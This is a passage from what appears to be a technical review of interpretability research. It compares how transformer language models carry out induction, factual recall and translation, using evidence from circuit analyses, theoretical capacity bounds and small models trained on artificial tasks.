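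After layer 9, the stream at the last position still favours "France" over "Paris". "Paris" overtakes it at the MLP block in layer 10. Lv and colleagues compare this to a function, get_capital(X), with the heads supplying X and the MLP block applying the function. To see how the block does this, they modelled its output as a weighted sum of the inputs from the heads and the stream, plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the vectors for country and capital, the constant points almost exactly from the country vector to the capital vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 means the same direction). The figure is high partly because the comparison leaves out every other direction. For the block's whole output, the similarity within the same plane was only 0.361.

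L9H8 also does some of the lookup itself. When the researchers applied its matrices to the starting vector of a country's name, before any other part of the model had processed it, some correct capitals were among the top results. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that heads hold mappings from subjects to attributes.

L10H0 was still active on another kind of fact, with prompts such as "iPhone is developed by", but L9H8 was not. Lv and colleagues add that L10H0 is active even in tasks that depend entirely on the prompt, citing earlier work that includes the gift task. They describe L10H0 as an amplifier for whichever answer the model already favours.

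If this is right, at least one important part of the recall circuit isn't specific to recall, which supports the view that models combine general parts with a few specific ones. The evidence is still limited. Lv and colleagues compared only two kinds of fact in their main analysis of these heads, and their claim about tasks that depend on the prompt rests on other studies. The gift task also differs from continuing a random sequence, so L10H0 might play no part in induction.

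The format of the prompt also affects which heads are involved. When Lv and colleagues put one or two completed examples before the question, L9H8 and L10H0 remained important, but L8H11 also began to move the country's name. Another head, L8H6, attended to the capitals in the examples, perhaps detecting that the answer should be the name of a city. Translation studies often use several examples, so some of the heads they report may process the examples rather than translate.

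### Variation between facts and models

Later work makes a single circuit for factual recall seem less likely. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several mechanisms whose outputs add up. Some of its "mixed heads" take useful information from both the subject and the relation. For "Mike Trout plays the sport of", baseball ranked first in what one such head took from the name and second in what it took from the other words. When the researchers stopped the name from influencing most of those other words, baseball fell to fourth in what the head took from them. So the relation alone still favoured baseball somewhat, probably because it narrows the options to sports.

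*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how concentrated the features specific to that relation are in individual heads. A circuit for capitals might therefore be more or less compact than one for people's employers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also argues against a single compact location. Such redundancy would make ablation a less reliable test.

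Recall also varies between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated causal tracing in GPT-J and found much the same pattern as in GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token. The paper's explanation is that these layers assemble multi-token names, and a further test suggested that attention there was not important for retrieving the fact.

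Early attention may do more than this in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that, in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks to recall at the subject's last token. If so, the common summary that "facts are in the MLP blocks" is partly a result of researchers having studied GPT models first.

### Translating words

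Word-level translation is the form of translation closest to induction and factual recall, because the answer is often a single token. Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as 'English: "cloud" - 中文: "', where 中文 means Chinese. They mainly studied Llama 2 7B, using path patching, a finer version of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while keeping the model's other activations fixed.

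Fewer than 5% of attention heads changed the score of the right translation by more than 1%. Most were in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Ablating them sharply reduced accuracy, while ablating random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. The researchers sorted the important heads by where they look:

- **Source heads** look at the word to be translated.
- **Indicator heads** look at the names of the languages and at punctuation such as the colon.
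- **Positional heads** look mostly at neighbouring tokens.

The important MLP blocks were mainly after layer 15, where patching one could change the answer's score by more than 5%. Patching the MLP block in the last layer changed it by 70%. Information about the source word built up in the inputs to these blocks between layers 15 and 25 and then declined, while their outputs moved towards the translation. The heads therefore seem to collect the word and the instruction, and the MLP blocks seem to turn them into an answer.

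The steps in translation are more like those in factual recall than those in induction. The source word takes the place of the country, and the name of the target language takes the place of "capital". As in Lv and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, attention heads bring the inputs to the last position and later MLP blocks find the answer. Translation is most likely to overlap with induction in the positional heads, because induction also needs a head that attends to a neighbouring token. The two tasks might use different heads for this.

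The important heads were largely the same for different languages. Pairs of translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of these heads, and opposite directions, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared more than 70%. Fine-tuning only 64 heads improved translation about as much as fine-tuning the whole model. These results suggest a translation circuit that is fairly general across languages, but they don't show which of its heads the model also uses for other tasks.

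### Language heads and meaning heads

In whole-sentence translation, Lasnier and colleagues separated the heads that choose the language from those that preserve the meaning. Their clean prompts contained five example translations and a new sentence to translate, with no instruction. They then corrupted the examples in two ways:

| What the corruption removes | How the examples change | Heads that this finds |
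|---|---|---|
| The target language | correct translations, but into a mixture of other languages | language heads |
| The link in meaning | unrelated sentences in the right language | translation heads |

For each head, they measured

Δ = log p(y | corrupted prompt, head's output from clean prompts) − log p(y | corrupted prompt)

where y is the correct next token and the head's output is an average over clean prompts. A large Δ means that the head carries information which the corruption removed. A sentence has many tokens, so the researchers measured Δ at the token where the clean and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. Simply using the first token found many of the same top heads.

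Lasnier and colleagues tested 20 translation directions, with English as either the source or the target. In Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, less than 1% of the total, and they were mostly the same for every direction. The researchers describe the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads as mostly disjoint. This is accurate, but the two sets shared about 23% of their heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with the 5% expected from random sets of that size.

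The researchers then tested whether the heads were enough to produce translations. They gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs that about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads had produced on earlier prompts. The model translated about as well as it did when told which languages to use. It translated poorly when they added the outputs of only one kind of head.

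These outputs are averages over many sentences, so they can't carry the meaning of any particular sentence. They more likely specify what the model should do with the sentence, much like the output of function vector heads, which represents the task shown in a model's examples. The translation heads' outputs worked almost as well when taken from a different language pair, with exceptions such as Wolof, which the model handles badly. The language heads' outputs depended on the target language. When the researchers converted them into words, the results for Swahili included "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and those for French included "Quebec".

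The effects of ablating heads depended on the direction of translation. When the model translated from English, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. Removing translation heads lowered quality more gradually, and the model often repeated the source sentence or produced a bad translation. When the model translated into English, removing translation heads did the most damage, and the output stayed in English whichever heads were removed. The researchers attribute this to English being the model's default language. Removing the same number of random heads did not have these effects.

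When a model loses its translation heads and repeats the English source, this suggests that it can still copy text. One would expect this if verbatim copying and translation use at least partly different heads. The result is not a clean double dissociation between language and meaning, because the model has also failed to write in the target language, so losing the heads affects both.

### Meanings without a language

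According to *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), Wendler and colleagues (2024) suggested that multilingual models "think" mainly in English in their middle layers. Zhang and colleagues' word-level study found something similar. When Llama 2 7B translated the word for "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the changes made by the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 26 were closer to the English word than to the word in other languages. The similarity to English then declined before the model produced the Chinese answer.

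A middle stage that resembles English might not use English words. Both studies compare internal vectors with the vectors for words in the vocabulary. A vector that represents the meaning of "book" in no particular language could still be closest to the vector for the English word, because these models learned mostly from English text. Dumas and colleagues found that patching changed the output language of "lemon" without changing its meaning, which supports this interpretation. If the model had already selected an English word, it would still need to represent the target language separately to produce "limone".

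A language-neutral stage would help explain how different tasks can share parts, and there is evidence of sharing across languages outside translation. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the gift task in English and Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. The correlation between how often each head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72, and the important heads had the same roles in both languages. The correlation between the gift task and an unrelated task, both in English, was 0.48, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from heads that are active in many tasks.

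The circuits differed when the languages required different operations. The same researchers gave Qwen2-0.5B sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". Chinese verbs don't change form for the past tense, so in Chinese the model only has to repeat the verb. A head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was active mainly in English. The model used MLP blocks to mark the tense only in English. This suggests that a model can use a shared circuit and add parts when a language needs them.

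### Recalling facts in other languages

Asking for a fact in Japanese or French combines recall with something like translation, so researchers can compare the two inside one model. Lu and colleagues built 2,862 prompts about facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, covering ten relations such as a country's currency or religion. They tested Llama-3.2-3B with the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at earlier layers and converts it into word scores the way the model does after its last layer.

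On non-English prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and was on average the top prediction by layer 21. The answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last layers. This suggests that the model first recalls the fact in English, or in a form close to English, and then converts it into the prompt's language.

The model answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, it found the right English answer but failed to convert it, and in the rest it never reached the English answer. When the researchers asked it just to translate the answers from English, its accuracy was 56.1%, so it could often translate a word that it failed to convert during recall.

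Lu and colleagues then compared conversion with direct translation. In both, the English answer reached the last position by about layer 17, and MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27 were mainly responsible for producing the other language. The two tasks therefore looked alike at the level of components, but the neuron activations in those blocks were only partly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5 between the tasks. It is hard to judge how large that difference is without the corresponding figure for unrelated tasks.

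They also tried to make conversion more like translation. They subtracted the average residual stream on recall prompts from the average on translation prompts:

vector = average stream (translation) − average stream (recall)

Adding this vector to the stream at layer 21 during recall made the neuron activations more similar to those for translation. The model then correctly converted 67.74% of its right English answers, up from 39.56%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model has a good translation route but doesn't fully use it during recall. The vector may instead mainly signal that the answer should not be in English, which might improve conversion without engaging a separate route.

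A second intervention targeted the recall stage. The researchers averaged activations from prompts with five examples and added the result at an early layer when the model processed prompts with none. This increased the activity of the attention heads that matter most for recalling facts in English, and the model found the right English answer more often. With both interventions, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points across the languages.

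These results come from one model, but among the single-task studies they are the most direct evidence on whether recall and translation share parts. They suggest that recall in other languages uses much of the machinery for recall in English, followed by the same late MLP blocks as translation. They don't imply that recalling "Paris" from an English prompt uses those blocks in the same way, because the answer doesn't need to be converted into another language.

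### Comparing the separate studies

The studies behind the main accounts differ in almost every respect that could affect a circuit:

| Task | Study | Main models | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Elhage and colleagues | two-layer models without MLP blocks | reading the weights and attention patterns |
| Factual recall | Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | restoring activations after adding noise |
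| Factual recall | Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | blocking attention and removing layer outputs |
| Factual recall | Lv and colleagues | GPT-2 small | path patching with other countries |
| Translation | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | path patching without a target language |
| Translation | Lasnier and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | patching heads with two kinds of corrupted example |

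These studies don't establish that induction depends on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks, because they didn't all examine both components. Elhage and colleagues studied induction in models that had no MLP blocks. Lasnier and colleagues looked only at heads, so their results don't show how much translation depends on MLP blocks. When Hanna and colleagues extracted circuits for several tasks from complete models, every circuit included every MLP block.

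Some of the contrast between "argument" heads in recall and "indicator" heads in translation may also come from how the researchers corrupted their prompts. Lv and colleagues swapped the country but kept the question about capitals, while Zhang and colleagues removed the request to translate.

The word "head" can refer to somewhat different units in different models. In the original transformer design, each head has its own matrices that determine which positions it attends to and what it copies. As *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) explains, many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the matrices that describe the positions they attend to and the content they copy. Heads in such a group are less independent of each other than heads in GPT-2. A head's number in GPT-2 small, such as L9H8, also can't be used to find a counterpart in Llama 2 7B, so comparisons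 between models have to rely on what heads do or how deep they are.

Comparing studies of the same model removes only some of these problems. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 7B and compared the results with the heads Zhang and colleagues had identified for translating English into Chinese. Four of the earlier study's top five heads were language heads, as one might expect, because its corrupted prompts removed the name of the target language. But head 8 in layer 31, which Zhang and colleagues had ranked first, had almost no effect in the new analysis. Two studies of translation in the same model can therefore get different results for the most important head, so a difference between a published recall circuit and a published translation circuit is weak evidence that the tasks use different heads.

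## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Theorists can avoid the difficulties of comparing published circuits by working out how small a transformer can be and still do each task. Other researchers have trained small transformers on artificial data, so they can choose what the model has to copy and what it has to remember.

### Why induction takes two layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define induction as giving, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for every sequence of n tokens only if

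h · d · p ≥ c · n

where h is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vectors, p is the number of bits used for each number, and c is a constant. A single layer therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, and p only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but only Alice can send anything. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, she has to send at least k bits. Now suppose her bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third. They write the sequence

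0 **0** 0 **1** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

in which Alice's bits are in bold and Bob has put a question mark before the bit he wants. A model that can do induction will continue the final question mark with 1, which is Bob's answer.

In a one-layer model, what a head takes from each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's choice and send him the total, which takes about d · p bits per head. Bob adds the contributions of his symbols and reads off the model's answer. A model that solves the task therefore cannot have h · d · p much smaller than k, because Alice would then have sent fewer bits than the task requires. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can record, at each of Alice's bits, which symbol Bob put before it.

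The theorem covers one-layer models with an MLP block, since it allows any function before and after the attention step. But it applies only to models with limited precision that are right on every sequence, and it is not very restrictive at realistic sizes. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, h · d · p is about 147,000, far more than the bound requires for the model's 1,024-token limit. The need for two layers also isn't unique to induction; *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar limit for checking whether brackets are balanced.

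*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for induction, without MLP blocks. In its construction, the first head attends based only on position and the second based only on content. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the model has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

### Facts as entries in a matrix

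For factual recall, the main question is how many facts fit into a given number of weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a table of keys and stored values like the one that Meng and colleagues edited. To store the pairs x → f(x), they set

W = Σₓ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

where e(x) is the vector for the input and u(f(x)) is the vector for the answer. Multiplying W by the vector for "France" gives the vector for "Paris" plus some interference from the other pairs. The interference is small because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another.

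A matrix with d rows and d columns can store N pairs in this way if d² is larger than N by a factor that depends on log N. An MLP block with w neurons can do the same if w · d is larger than N by a factor that depends on log N. Both results assume random vectors of length one and treat an answer as correct if it scores higher than every other answer. The result for a single matrix also assumes that no two inputs have the same answer.

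The logarithmic factor can be large. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition for storing N pairs in a single d × d matrix as d² much larger than N(log N)⁴. For 10,000 pairs, d would have to be well above 8,000, although a matrix with d = 100 already has 10,000 entries. Training did better than this construction in experiments by Nichani and colleagues, where the number of parameters needed grew only as N log N.

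A fact such as the capital of France depends on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). Nichani and colleagues therefore use prompts that contain one subject, one relation and random filler words. They assume that each pair of subject and relation has one answer and that different relations never share an answer. They prove that, under these assumptions, a one-layer transformer can answer every prompt correctly in either of two ways.

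One way to recall facts needs no MLP block. A head that attends to "France" raises the scores of everything stored about France, such as its capital and its president. Another head attends to "capital" and raises the scores of all capitals. Only "Paris" gets support from both heads. With S subjects, R relations and at most D answers per relation, the combined width of the heads must be at least about S + R, and the vectors must have at least about as many dimensions as the larger of R and D.

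The other way is to store the facts in an MLP block. The heads copy "France" and "capital" to the last position, and the block maps their sum to "Paris", much as Lv and colleagues described for GPT-2 small. The heads still need a combined width of about S + R to pick out the subject and relation, and w · d must be at least about S · R, the number of facts. This version also assumes that the neurons compute a high-degree polynomial and that w is at least about the largest number of facts with the same answer.

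Trained transformers could store facts in either attention layers or MLP blocks, even if many use MLP blocks. With 1,024 facts, Nichani and colleagues could make the MLP block smaller and the attention layer larger while keeping accuracy close to 100%, though the attention layer couldn't be too small. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compared an attention-only model with one that had an MLP block, at equal numbers of parameters. Accuracy rose linearly with size in the attention-only model but not in the other.

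Nichani and colleagues prove that a model of any design needs at least about S · R · log₂ D bits to store all S · R facts, where D is the number of possible answers to each. For 1,000 facts with eight possible answers each, the minimum is about 3,000 bits.

The same kind of matrix can also carry out induction. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built a two-layer induction circuit from three associative memories:

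| Where it is | What it links |
|---|---|
| Attention scores of the first head | each position to the one before it |
| Attention scores of the second head | each token to the record of that token left by the first head |
| Output of the second head | each token to its own output score |

These memories need one entry for each position or token, however many facts the model knows. In this account, induction and recall can use the same kinds of component, but their matrices contain different things, and recall needs more storage as the number of facts grows.

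### Freezing parts of the network

What a transformer learns to do may differ from what it could do. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a transformer need training for each task by freezing some of them at their random starting values. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*.

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 random pairs and then repeats the first half of one of them, and the model has to give the second half. This is essentially induction. In the memorisation task, the model has to learn 262,144 random pairs during training and reproduce them without seeing them in the prompt.

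| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation accuracy | Bits memorised per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| MLP blocks frozen | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Random attention pattern, the same for every prompt | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

Freezing the MLP blocks left retrieval intact but greatly reduced memorisation. This was partly because the model had only half as many parameters to train, but it also stored less than half as much per trained parameter.

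Retrieval failed when the attention pattern couldn't change with the prompt, as the theory predicts. Memorisation got worse too, by a third, so this isn't a clean double dissociation. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP blocks work together to memorise.

The model with frozen query and key matrices still formed a previous-token head and an induction head. This is more surprising, because these matrices determine which positions a head attends to. The vectors that enter the frozen matrices can change during training, so the rest of the model can learn to produce vectors that the random matrices match correctly. The same algorithm can therefore depend on different trained weights.

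Dong and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their results show which parts each task needs, but not whether a model that learns both tasks would use different parts for each.

### One model for copying and remembering

Bietti and colleagues trained models on sequences of characters that required both stored knowledge and learning from the prompt. Most characters were followed by others at the rates found in Shakespeare's works. These global pairs are the same in every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. A few trigger characters were instead followed by a character chosen afresh for each sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in another, so the model can only learn these pairs from the prompt.

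A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted what follows a trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were always the same characters, and 95% when they varied. These figures leave out the trigger's first appearance, where the answer isn't yet in the prompt. A one-layer model reached only about 55%. This result suggests more strongly than the theorem does that small one-layer models struggle with induction in practice.

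Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model to track what each matrix learned. They fixed several matrices at random values and replaced the MLP blocks with a single linear layer. That layer learned the global pairs quickly, while the induction circuit took longer to form. Later in training, the layer and the induction head's output matrix both drifted from the separate roles the researchers had predicted. This may be because the layer also receives the induction head's output, which it can use to help select between a global pair and a copied one.

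Attention heads can also store information about particular characters. When the trigger characters were always the same, the induction head was active only for them, so the model had stored a list of triggers inside the copying circuit.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) made the two kinds of prediction compete by training a two-layer model on sequences in which a trigger is followed half the time by a character specific to that sequence, and half the time by a generic "noise" character that is the same in every sequence. The trained model predicts both characters. When the researchers removed its second MLP block, the model gave the sequence-specific character a probability of about 0.98. The MLP block had stored the association between the trigger and the noise character, while the attention heads had learned to find the sequence-specific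 character.

They explain this with a theorem about the first step of training. The MLP layer can learn the generic pair from relatively few examples, whereas the attention layer needs more examples as the vocabulary grows. The theorem assumes a one-layer model with a linear MLP layer, perpendicular vectors and weights that start at zero. It supports the idea that the two kinds of knowledge separate because MLP blocks learn simple pairs faster.

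When Chen and colleagues trained a model without MLP blocks, its value matrix stored both the generic pair and the information for the sequence-specific prediction. The generic pair was in the matrix's weaker directions, and removing those directions left mostly the sequence-specific prediction. Counting shared components would show complete overlap here, even though the two functions can be separated within the matrix.

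Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. The model learned mainly along four directions in its weights. Three make up an induction circuit, one for each step, and the fourth maps a token directly to its usual partner, such as "Alan" to "Turing". The model could copy with only the first three directions and recall learned partners with only the fourth, but neither was enough for both. However, the direction for outputting a copied token and the direction for recalling partners are both in the model's final output matrix.

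The two circuits also affected each other's training. The model learned the remembered pairs first, which reduced the error that could drive learning of the induction circuit. Musat and colleagues prove that, once the remembered pairs are in place, the gradient for induction shrinks to a fraction of about

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. The proof assumes a large vocabulary, perpendicular vectors and fixed value matrices. If something similar happens in large models, it would give them a reason to use different circuits for copying and remembering, because each circuit would learn mainly from examples that the other can't handle.

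### Spare heads and helper directions

The textbook induction circuit has one head in each of two layers, but trained models often have more heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) trained a two-layer model without MLP blocks on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two images with random labels, then a third image of the same character as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label.

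Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy with all the others removed, and the others together reached about the same when only the strongest was removed. Three heads in the first layer acted as previous-token heads, and each was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. If another task relied on just one of these three, removing that head could harm the task but barely affect induction. The two tasks would then seem to use separate circuits, even though both used that head.

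Singh and colleagues also studied how the circuit forms, using a method they call clamping. They supplied the correct result of one step throughout training, so the model only had to learn the others. They identified three parts that develop together, which correspond to the previous-token, matching and copying steps.

The model learned the matching step more slowly when the data had more kinds of image, and the copying step more slowly when it had more labels. Because these steps depend on different properties of the data, it seems another task could share one of them without the rest. But the model learned only one task, so the study doesn't test this.

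Which heads a model uses for induction can also depend on its random starting weights. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues found that small changes to the starting weights could change which of these circuits formed. Sometimes a large starting weight outside a circuit helped that circuit to form, apparently by holding back a competing circuit. Two tasks might therefore share a head in one training run and not in another.

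In deeper models, the same researchers studied a two-step version of induction, in which the model looks up a token, finds what followed it, and then looks that up in turn. The trained circuits contained the directions needed for the task, plus a few "aiding" directions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Methods that treat each head as a single unit couldn't detect the aiding directions, because they lie within heads already in the circuit.

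### Choosing a stored mapping from examples

None of these studies trained a model to translate. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained a model on three tasks, each with its own random mapping from 64 kinds of item to 32 labels. Each prompt shows four items with their labels under one task, then another item that isn't among those four. The model can't copy the new item's label from the prompt, so it has to store all three mappings in its weights and use the examples to work out which one applies.

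The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a different circuit:

| Phase | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the new item | the new item | 30–40% |
| 2 | the labels in the examples | the new item | about 75% |
| 3 | each item, from the position of its label | the labels, which now carry their items | 100% |

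In phase 1, the model does not use the examples and guesses among the three tasks, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 2, it uses the labels to rule out some answers. In phase 3, it joins each item to its label and can identify the task. With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the heads still changed abruptly and could specialise in different circuits at the same time.

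The first layer in phase 3 does much the same as the previous-token head in induction, since each label comes just after its item. After that, an induction head would copy the label of one matching example, while this circuit uses the examples together to choose a stored mapping. A model that does both tasks could in principle use the same first-layer head for both, although Minegishi and colleagues didn't test this.

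Translation from examples has a similar structure, with languages in place of tasks. But in real translation examples, the output words alone usually reveal the target language, so a model may need less information about how each input relates to its output. This resembles the distinction Lasnier and colleagues drew between language heads and translation heads.

Without the examples, translating a single word is formally the same as recalling a fact. The source word is the subject, the target language is the relation, and the translation is the answer. Nichani and colleagues' construction would work for a bilingual dictionary, as long as no two target languages share a word and each word has only one translation.

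A rough count suggests that a multilingual model could store fewer entries by translating through an intermediate representation of meaning. Suppose it knows 10,000 words in each of ten languages. Storing every translation directly takes 100,000 words times nine target languages, or 900,000 entries. Storing the meaning of each word, and the word for each meaning in each language, takes only 200,000. This would favour the language-neutral stage that Dumas and colleagues found evidence for. However, a large model may have enough capacity not to need the saving. The count also leaves out words with several meanings and whole sentences, where word order and grammar matter.

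### From small models to large ones

These results show that circuits for induction and recall can differ. Induction needs an attention pattern that changes with the prompt, while recall needs storage that grows with the number of facts. But a theorem about the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't determine what a larger model will learn. A model with dozens of layers has room for separate circuits and for heads used in both tasks. Recall also needs attention to find the subject and relation, so the presence of attention heads in both circuits isn't evidence that they share an algorithm.

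The artificial tasks also differ from ordinary factual recall. In the work of Bietti and colleagues, the second character of a global pair depends only on the first, so these pairs are more like "of" followed by "the" than like France and Paris. Chen and colleagues recognise this difference and classify factual recall as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine a subject with a relation.

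They tested the distinction in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using the prompt "Madrid is located in". The full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. When they simplified some of the MLP matrices by keeping only their strongest directions, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. This means that the MLP blocks in a larger model can hinder recall as well as support it, so the division between attention for copying and MLP blocks for remembering doesn't carry over directly from small models to real facts. The result doesn't show that attention heads stored the fact, which could have been in the directions the researchers kept or in the MLP blocks they left alone.

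## Circuits for many tasks compared in the same model

Extracting circuits for several tasks from the same model in the same way avoids most of the problems of comparing separate studies. Six studies do this. Five have already come up, and the sixth is *Beyond Patching* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied word-level translation. None of the six compares circuits for all three tasks, but most include a task close to induction or factual recall.

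| Study | Models | Unit | Closest to induction | Closest to factual recall | Closest to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | attention heads | none | none | none |
| Variengien and Winsor | 18 models, 125 million to 70 billion parameters | whole layers | looking up a random string in a list | facts about countries and people | finding the surname that fits a French, Spanish or German passage |
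| Hanna and colleagues | five models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | edges, components, neurons | repeating a random token (Echo) | capitals | none |
| Li and Subramani | five models, 2 to 4 billion parameters | components, neurons | multiple-choice questions about a colour in the prompt | school science questions | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | heads, MLP matrices | none | capitals, people's countries | none |
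| *Architecture, Not Scale* | three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models | attention heads | repeated random tokens | 493 short facts | none |

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

When Merullo and colleagues published their comparison in 2023, a common criticism of circuit research was that each circuit explained only one narrow task. They responded by showing that the gift and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium overlap by 78%, measured as intersection over union (IoU). The gift circuit has 29 attention heads, the colour circuit has 28, and they share 25. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two, for an IoU of 0.04.

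The overlap figure covers attention heads only. The researchers used path patching, working backwards from the output and keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage. They let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs freely, so no MLP block could enter either circuit. The two tasks are also similar, since both require the model to pick one word out of several in the prompt. High overlap isn't inevitable even among heads. The researchers point out that the published GPT-2 small circuit for giving a later year shares essentially no heads with that model's gift circuit.

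Both circuits in GPT-2 Medium contain induction heads, such as head 3 in layer 9. These heads help detect a repeated name in the gift task and a repeated object in the colour task. They pass a signal to later heads rather than copying the answer themselves, because the answer isn't the word that followed the first appearance of the name or object. An induction head can therefore belong to the circuit for a task that isn't induction.

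### The same order of steps

Variengien and Winsor compared far more tasks, but at the level of whole layers. They wrote 15 tasks in six groups, which include induction, factual recall and translation. The translation tasks only require the model to give a surname from the prompt, so they provide little evidence about how models find a word in another language. The factual prompts do require recall, with questions such as "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?". They tested 18 models and analysed the 106 combinations of model and task in which accuracy was above 70%.

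For each combination, they took two prompts from the same task and patched the residual stream at the last position from the first into the second, one layer at a time. Suppose the first prompt asks for the continent of France and the second asks for the capital of Japan. There are three typical results, depending on the layer:

- **Early layers:** the patch changes nothing, and the model answers "Tokyo".
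- **Middle layers:** the model answers "Asia", which combines the first prompt's question with the second prompt's country.
- **Late layers:** the model gives the first prompt's answer, "Europe".

The paper's text swaps the early and late answers when it defines the boundaries between these ranges, but its graphs show them correctly. In 98 of the 106 combinations, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to the right answer. This supports the paper's account that the model processes the request first and retrieves the item second, whether the item is in the prompt or in the weights.

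Induction fits this pattern less well. In most models the middle range came earlier for induction than for other tasks, which makes sense because the request is only a string to look up. In large models the mixed answer mostly didn't appear. Variengien and Winsor suggest that these models have enough heads to carry out both steps at once in the same layers. They can't explain why, in Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the mixed answer was most likely at layer 42 for induction, recall and translation alike.

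These results only weakly support the hypothesis of a single retrieval procedure. The patch replaces the residual stream at the last position but doesn't change the information about Japan at earlier positions. The model will therefore answer "Asia" as long as the question reaches the last position before the model fetches the answer, regardless of how it fetches it. Different tasks can also use quite different heads in the same layer.

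Variengien and Winsor found such variation even within one task. In Pythia-2.8b, they listed the components that each accounted for more than 3% of the direct effect on the answer to a question about a story. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of these components. Little of this variation comes from the method, since repeating the analysis on the same prompt with new corrupted prompts gave an overlap of 83%. The overlap was higher among prompts with the same question, ranging from 23% for questions about the city to 56% for questions about the time of day.

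### Edges in larger models

Hanna and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models separate grammar from knowledge and reasoning, as the human brain appears to. Five of their ten tasks involve the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five involve its use, such as naming capitals or tracking which object is in which box. Using 500 examples per task, they extracted circuits from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and a Qwen model (listed as Qwen-2 in the text but Qwen 2.5 in the accuracy table).

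The median IoU between the edges of two circuits was 0.11. It was slightly higher for two tasks about form (0.15) than for two about use (0.11). The gift, colour and box tasks averaged 0.27, so they form a group here too, but with much less overlap than the 78% in GPT-2 Medium.

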